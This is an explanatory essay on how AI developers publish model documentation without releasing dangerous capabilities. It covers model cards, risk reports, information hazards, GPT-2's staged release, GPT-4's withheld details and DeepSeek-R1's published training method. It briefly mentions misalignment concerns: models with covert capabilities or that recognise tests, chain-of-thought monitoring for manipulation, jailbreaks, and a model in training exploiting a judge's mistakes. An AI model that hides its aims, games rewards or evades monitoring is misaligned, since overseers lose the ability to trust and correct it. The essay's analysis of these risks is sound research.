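# Publishing AI model documentation without releasing usable capabilities

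## What model documentation contains and when a reader could use it

Model documentation is what a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) publishes about a model's purpose, testing, capabilities and failures. It ranges from one-page summaries to reports of more than two hundred pages. Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators depend on it because most of them cannot inspect a model themselves. Some of this material could help a reader rebuild a dangerous capability, or draw it out of a model that is already on sale. Developers have tried several ways to deal with this problem. In 2019 the US company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse between them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has rules for redacting its risk reports.

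### Model cards

The oldest of these formats is the model card, proposed by a mostly Google team in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper recommended that anyone who releases a trained model attach a record of one or two pages. The team was concerned about bias, because commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women and the fault was discovered only after the products were in use.

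They proposed nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version and type
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among the faces it labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups. A buyer can act on that finding, but it doesn't help anyone build a smile detector.

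Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that if the training data are confidential, basic facts about the groups in them are enough. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside model cards.

### System cards and risk reports

A model reaches the public as part of a product that includes an interface, filters and connections to other software. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model alone to an engine without a car. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. They say a system card contains an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users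 how systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds rank content.

System cards from the companies that build the most capable models are now mainly reports on safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, refusals of harmful requests, and how the model behaves when it operates a computer on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), health advice, false statements and deception of users. Google splits this material between a short model card and a long safety report. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat models (accounts of who could do harm and by what steps), outside testing, and elicitation (the prompts, tools and surrounding software that get the best performance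 out of a model).

A risk report argues how much risk a developer's models pose overall, given its safeguards, rather than assessing a single launch. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. Each must cover all publicly available models, plus any internal models that Anthropic judges to add significant risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.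 Because the case is divided into separate claims, a critic can challenge one and see what else depends on it.

### Who reads the documents

Mitchell and colleagues had seven kinds of reader in mind: AI practitioners, developers of rival models, software developers who build on a model, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, technically skilled people who want to adapt one, and people affected by a model's decisions. Their needs differ. A hospital, for example, wants to know how a model performs on patients like its own and whether the latest update changed that. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), hospitals, schools and public agencies often cannot find this out because developers scatter the information across cards, papers and blog posts and do not keep it current.

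Journalists look for admissions, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) is based on the company's own August risk report. Outside evaluators want the argument and the evidence for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

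Longer documentation does not always help readers. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Google's decision to publish a 217-page safety report alongside a 14-page model card, but complained that he could not work out what some scores meant.

### Four routes from a document to use

A reader may want the capability itself, and documents can help with that in four quite different ways.

Having a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, gives the most complete access to it. Someone with the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and can alter it by further training. They still need hardware large enough to run it and, to alter it, data and some skill. A report does not contain weights, but a model card often accompanies a download that does.

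Training details (the architecture, data, computing power and methods behind a model) require far more from the reader, who has to gather the data, pay for the computing and employ people who can fix a training run when it goes wrong. Who benefits depends on what is published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that were close to reaching it themselves. Code is more useful to weaker groups, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper, and weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training.

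Elicitation methods are useful only to someone who already has access to the model, through an account or a downloaded copy. They may then require almost no resources to apply. However, a developer that hosts the model can still intervene. Google, for example, lists monitoring after launch and action against accounts among its safeguards.

The last route is a finished output, such as a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program). Someone can use an exploit without the model or much expertise, as long as the target still has the flaw. Outputs can also be used to train a second model, which is called distillation, but this requires computing power and a large number of outputs, so the few transcripts in a system card would help little.

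### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its model, Tern, is good at finding bugs in Larkspur, a program that prints labels for seed packets. The developer could support the claim at five levels of detail.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What it adds for a reader who wants to check | What it adds for a reader who wants to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Tern found 14 of 20 planted bugs | A number to compare with other models | News that the task is within reach |
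| Task description | Tern read the source code and had five attempts at each bug; one success was enough | Grounds for judging whether the score supports the claim | A rough idea of the conditions in which it works |
| Transcript | The full record of one attempt | Evidence of how Tern got there: by analysis, or from a telltale comment that an engineer left in the code | A sequence of steps to imitate |
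| Prompts and tools | The exact instructions and the software around the model | The means to repeat the test, given access to Tern | The same means, ready for use on other programs |
| Working output | The 14 bugs, each with an input that crashes Larkspur | Proof of every bug within minutes, without access to Tern | A way to crash Larkspur without Tern |

The two right-hand columns do not increase at the same rate. The task description helps the checker a great deal but the would-be user very little. If all the bugs are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only 21% of single attempts will find a given bug at least once in five tries about 69% of the time, since 1 − 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.69. So "14 of 20" is compatible with a model that fails about four times out of five, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

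The prompts and tools help both readers a great deal, and in the same way. The working output, here the 14 bugs, is the easiest proof to use, but readers can't learn from it how to find the next bug, and it can't be used for harm once Larkspur's makers have fixed the program. They are the obvious people to receive it first. A developer could send them the bugs, give the prompts and tools to an outside evaluator, and publish the task description for everyone. This approach, called tiered access, gives readers different levels of detail depending on who they are and what they need.

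### True information that does harm

The danger on the right of that table is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms, including data hazards, which come from specific data such as a weapon's blueprint. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without a blueprint, because a capable reader will work out the details and because merely showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility among many that are already public, so that an adversary no longer has to search for it.

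Under this scheme, Larkspur's crashing inputs are a data hazard, and even the score alone carries some risk, since people can learn from it where to look. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can also backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is valuable.

Bostrom set out to catalogue such harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of openness.

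### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, attempted part of that weighing by asking whether publishing a piece of research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth or public scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that publication helps misusers more does not by itself settle whether to publish.

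Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would learn without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. The more likely attackers are to make the discovery themselves or get it from one another, the less a publication adds. Another group may also be about to publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as an excuse for publishing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

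An attacker must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge. This means finding the work, understanding it and supplying whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may require a large investment. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle band the "Goldilocks zone". Attackers can also use knowledge meant for defence, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid detection.

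The same two tests apply to defenders, along with some others. Publication helps defenders if it brings more people to work on a remedy, an effective remedy exists, and they can spread it at a bearable cost. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

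Nearly all these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. This is why the custom in computer security is to warn the vendor first and the public soon after. Both OpenAI and its critics invoked this custom in the argument over GPT-2.

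Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that computer security's custom of disclosing vulnerabilities transfers to AI, because much AI misuse exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which people have good reason to keep. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. Grover's developers found that fake news articles written by the model were harder to catch once they had been filtered to those that slipped past its detector, unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting false voices might also require surveillance of ordinary calls. Large platforms employ their own AI researchers and would probably have had the defensive insight without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do net damage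 to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

The argument is strongest for imitation and persuasion, the misuses that worried people in 2020. The safety documents of 2026 also discuss at length models that find flaws in software, where the same reasoning favors disclosure more because digital systems are the easiest to repair. But this reasoning applies only to individual bugs. After Larkspur's makers have fixed all 14, Tern's prompts and tools remain just as useful against other programs. Institutions for reporting flaws are also less developed for AI than for software. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws, existing channels are fragmented and researchers have to report the same flaw several times.

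### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift, which applies the idea of counterfactual possession, is how much more a person can do with a given source of help than without it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams of experts worked on biological and other scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These estimates are weaker evidence than the timing of a team that worked unaided. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved many days on plans that would probably not have succeeded.

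Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible by existing means. It can be small even when uplift is large. If anyone can already download a model as good as Tern, then releasing Tern adds little risk, even if it would greatly help a novice who had no model at all. The measure's weakness is that each developer can point to the previous developer's release, so every step may look harmless while the total risk rises. This is a good reason for risk reports to assess both overall and marginal risk, as GovAI notes Anthropic's do. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but doubted that a method based on small comparisons would catch a model that eventually did.

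### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A developer may also leave something out because a rival could benefit from it. Bostrom calls information that strengthens someone who means harm an enemy hazard, and information that lets another firm weaken one's competitive position an intellectual property hazard. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes the training data only as public material from the internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Readers cannot tell from this description whether OpenAI withheld details because it feared misuse, competition or both.

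Readers can sometimes infer why a developer withheld information from the kind of information it is. The price of a data licence would interest competitors but wouldn't help someone trying to cause harm. The exact wording that defeats a safety filter has little commercial value and could obviously be abused. The motive for withholding a training method is harder to infer, because a technique that makes a model much more capable is valuable to a rival and may be just as valuable to someone who would misuse it. In these cases, a reader needs the developer's stated reason for the omission and confirmation from someone independent who has seen the missing passage.

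## GPT-2 and GPT-4: holding back the weights, then the training details

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any passage a user gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, came with a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text from it. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It did explain that it had built the dataset from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three points from other users.

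OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected that delaying its release would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

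### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before it released the next.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
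| May | 355 million | 23% | A large set of outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first listed the three smaller GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised those figures. The date of the last release stage comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site that covered the release that day.

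Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this took, what people were already doing with the small model, and how soon others might publish an equivalent. It concluded that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model, so releasing it would add little. This is an early use of the concept of marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term.

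OpenAI also shared the larger versions with outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

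In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

### What OpenAI found by November

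Researchers at Cornell later asked people to score the credibility of each model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model, released in May, scored 6.07; the 774-million-parameter model, released in August, scored 6.72; and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full model. But that comparison leaves out the 0.65-point increase between the May and August releases, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May release.

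The Middlebury researchers showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

That finding is hard to interpret because machine-written text was difficult to recognise. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also 49,500 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct.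 At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven would be correct.

The staged release therefore produced useful measurements of credibility and detection, but only weak evidence about whether anyone was misusing the model. OpenAI published GPT-2 with a model card, based on the format Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, that described some of the biases OpenAI had found.

### The Brown University replication

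In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy that they had trained themselves. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they started from the code for Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to study fake news. They changed the code to match the training objective in OpenAI's paper and kept most of Grover's settings.

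The students rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, using an existing archive of Reddit posts and a modified version of an existing open-source program for collecting the linked pages. They also used the tool that divides text into the units GPT-2 processes, which OpenAI had published with its small models. Google supplied the computing power. The students estimated its value at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would cost much less.

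The paper gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned the data, and the students tried several times to contact its authors without success. By the students' own figures, their model still scored similarly to OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran, which measured how well a model predicts text.

Gokaslan and colleagues justified releasing the weights by arguing that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that if two newcomers could reproduce it, many others could too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text generated by similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

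AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the episode as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. An earlier attempt suggests it was harder than that. Connor Leahy, another student, had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but he lacked some of the details. In *Addendum*, a note on his results, he reported that his model was far worse. On two standard tests where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79 and 109.47, compared with GPT-2's 18.67 and 8.63. He decided not to release it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

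The two attempts differed in their starting points as well as in the students' skill. The Brown team began with working code for a very similar model, whose settings had already proved sound. A published description is much more useful when other groups have released the parts it leaves out, and the developer who writes it can't control whether they do.

Computing also became cheaper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's full size at $672, about one seventy-fifth of the Brown estimate. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported that the smallest version by then took 90 minutes and $20 to train. Better hardware, software and data all contributed. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its description of GPT-2, which only a few laboratories could use in February 2019 but a hobbyist could afford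 to use five years later.

The students' dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it became the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original. Facebook used it to help train a language model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI then built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, so the detector depended in part on a public copy of the data OpenAI had withheld.

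### The argument over the decision

Some researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover and had also released it in stages, applauded the intent but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

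This reply doesn't refute the charge, since an experiment in publication can also be good advertising, but it gives a reason for the decision that holds even if GPT-2 was harmless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, similarly thought that staged release achieved little for a model so easily copied but might set a useful precedent.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the restriction. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang first wrote that the unselected samples had similar problems, then added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page and that the unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones than he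 had thought.

Zhang also distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be faked, whereas awareness doesn't protect them from a bomb. He therefore wanted knowledge of GPT-2's abilities to spread as widely as possible. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also works better for a single striking fake than for spam or abuse, which can do harm through volume even when readers are suspicious.

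Zhang also worried about science, because researchers check one another's claims by running the code. He feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI if it stopped sharing. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) countered that OpenAI had met the usual standard for papers on language. It had released some code and disclosed how many attempts each of its hand-picked samples took, which few papers did. But Leahy's experience supports Zhang, since Leahy needed OpenAI's help to establish how far his model fell short of the original.

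Zhang accepted that a short delay could be sensible for some deceptive technologies if the developer committed to a release date in advance. OpenAI never set a firm date, but it released everything except the training code and the full dataset within nine months.

Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong. Clark considered bad timing a serious problem for anyone who uses forecasts of AI risk to justify present policy.

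### Rules for publishing

The dispute led several groups to propose general rules. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone published *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* in July 2019. They described release as a choice along three dimensions:

- **Content.** A developer can release a system that anyone can run, or only the trained model, the source code, the data or a paper, each in more or less detail.
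- **Timing.** It can release at once, on a set date, after a periodic review, or after some outside event, such as another group's replication.
- **Distribution.** It can release to everyone, to people who apply individually, or to groups that have passed a safety check.

GPT-2's staged release varied all three. The public received larger models over time, while partners had earlier access to the largest.

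A second paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), identified three main reasons researchers disagreed so strongly. They differed over whether misuse is a greater danger than the concentration of power in a few wealthy laboratories, and over whether withholding works at all when another group may publish anyway. They also differed over how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which determines whether it is worth practising on harmless ones.

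Whittlestone and Ovadya then listed five questions for the field: what release options exist, when a developer should use each, what process should govern the choice, who should take part in it, and who should manage and pay for the arrangement. OpenAI had answered the first two for GPT-2, but it made the final decisions alone. Biology and computer security already had institutions to handle such decisions. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that without similar institutions in AI, a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

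*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended that a neutral "staged release board" decide who receives early access. An auditor whose access depends on the developer may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that pressure.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies and research groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, heads of laboratories to review those harms early in a project and commend staff who identify them, and conferences to assess risky papers through a separate process. These recommendations cover how to make decisions but don't specify which details a developer should withhold.

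Staged release also requires the developer to keep unreleased weights secure between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, whose earlier work with Dafoe compared how publication helps attackers and defenders, proposed another approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He pointed out that the debate over publication had treated an AI model as information that a developer either shares or keeps. But a model is also a tool that people can use without having a copy of it.

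Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a controlled interface. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying the model. Both are much easier when the model runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can still change the rules after launch.

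OpenAI had begun to work this way in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It published a detailed paper, including the model's size and the mix of training data, and sold access through an interface. People could use the model and read a good deal about how it was made, but outside researchers could study only what the interface let them see. Selling access this way also brings the developer income and gives it a great deal of control over who may use the model, so it satisfies commercial interests as well as safety concerns. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access further with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing a system card without releasing the model generally.

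### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, this time withholding most of the training details as well as the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contained extensive test results, including a simulated bar exam score around the top 10% of candidates. It also showed that OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller training runs. An accompanying system card described the risks that more than 50 outside experts had helped to test, and compared an early version's answers with the launch version's.

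On how OpenAI had built the model, the report gave only an outline. GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it with human feedback. The report omitted:

- the details of the architecture, including the number of parameters
- the hardware
- the amount of computing used in training
- how OpenAI had assembled the dataset
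- the training method

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-4's training details were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these parties, so the public had no way to learn who, if anyone, had checked the omissions.

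Critics objected that the two reasons could not be told apart. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was more pressing than safety at the time, and that he expected safety to matter more later. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that secrecy about the training data was itself a safety problem, because users need to know what biases a model may have absorbed to decide where not to use it.

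The two reasons, safety and competition, overlap because they concern the same organisations. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so large companies and governments were almost the only groups that could have used the missing details straight away. OpenAI's system card warned that a race between developers could lower safety standards, so keeping a method from rivals could count as a safety measure, though it would also protect OpenAI's lead.

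GPT-2's history gives some support to OpenAI's decision to withhold training details. A published training method that only rich laboratories can afford today may be cheap to use in five years, and the developer cannot withdraw it then. But this argument is stronger for some of the withheld details than for others. A full training recipe would save an imitator a great deal of work. The total amount of computing would be much less useful to an imitator, and it would help outsiders judge how quickly the field was advancing.

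Withholding the details did not keep the capability exclusive for long. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and reported that it performed comparably to GPT-4 on many tasks. Meta also published a long paper on how it had trained the model. Secrecy may have delayed such models, but no one can know by how much.

### Disclosure since GPT-4

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including data, computing, risks and use. The average in the first edition, in October 2023, was 37. GPT-4 scored 48, the third-highest of ten models, even though OpenAI had withheld details of how it was trained.

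The average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions and assessed several companies for the first time. Training data and the computing power used for training were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. However, its models are less capable than the leading ones, so it may have less to fear from misuse or imitation.

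## DeepSeek-R1: what a published training method lets others build

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the model's ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. More of this training and more time to reason about each question both raised o1's scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

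The post left out the training problems, the reward, the algorithm and the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought, the model's written intermediate reasoning, and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Its main argument was that developers might one day monitor a model by reading the chain for signs that it was manipulating a user, but that this would work only if they had not trained the model to make its reasoning presentable. OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had drawbacks.

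The competitive reason later proved strong, because written reasoning is excellent training material for other models. OpenAI's post included far too few examples for that purpose, but it revealed to every competitor that the approach worked, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) noted that OpenAI's silence about its method had led to many attempts to replicate it.

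### The published method

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, published its training method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It also released the weights of two large reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and of six smaller ones. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, with much more on costs, training data and safety tests.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means it had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

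The next ingredient was a set of problems whose answers a computer can check. For R1 these included 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming-contest problems. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also gets a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge answers to these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

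The last step is to compare answers within a group. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and is right four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt will do. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

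If all 16 answers are wrong, none of them is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model must therefore be good enough to answer correctly occasionally.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way without showing it any worked examples. Over thousands of training steps, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check and correct its earlier reasoning. The January paper reports that its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the revised paper's tables list a final score of 77.9%.

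R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions. It then retrained the base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

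| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (same base, no reasoning training of this kind) | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, programming-contest rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |

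DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China. It also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which was held after R1's training, and R1 solved 75% of the problems. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 2024 result.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor. That figure covers R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of the retraining samples, but not the earlier experiments on smaller models. The base model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the reasoning training was about 5% of the combined cost.

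### Building from the description

*DeepSeek-R1* reported an experiment that other groups could compare their own results with directly. DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model that Alibaba had already released, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 training steps.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes an independent attempt at similar training from the same base model. Its developers reported better results than DeepSeek's on three tests with a tenth of the training steps. They used PPO with simple rewards for correct answers and dropped one of DeepSeek's limits on how far training could move the model from its starting point. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered less than the general recipe of a capable base model, checkable problems and a reward for correct answers. They released their code, settings, training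 data and weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to these training methods, dates the work to 31 March 2025, about ten weeks after R1.

Other groups soon did better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero at 48.1% on AIME 2024. Two other projects that began with the same base model reached 50.0%, and a third, VAPO, reached 60.4%.

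### Building from the outputs

A second way to gain a model's capability is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. That model doesn't have to discover a good way of reasoning by trial and error, because every example already contains one.

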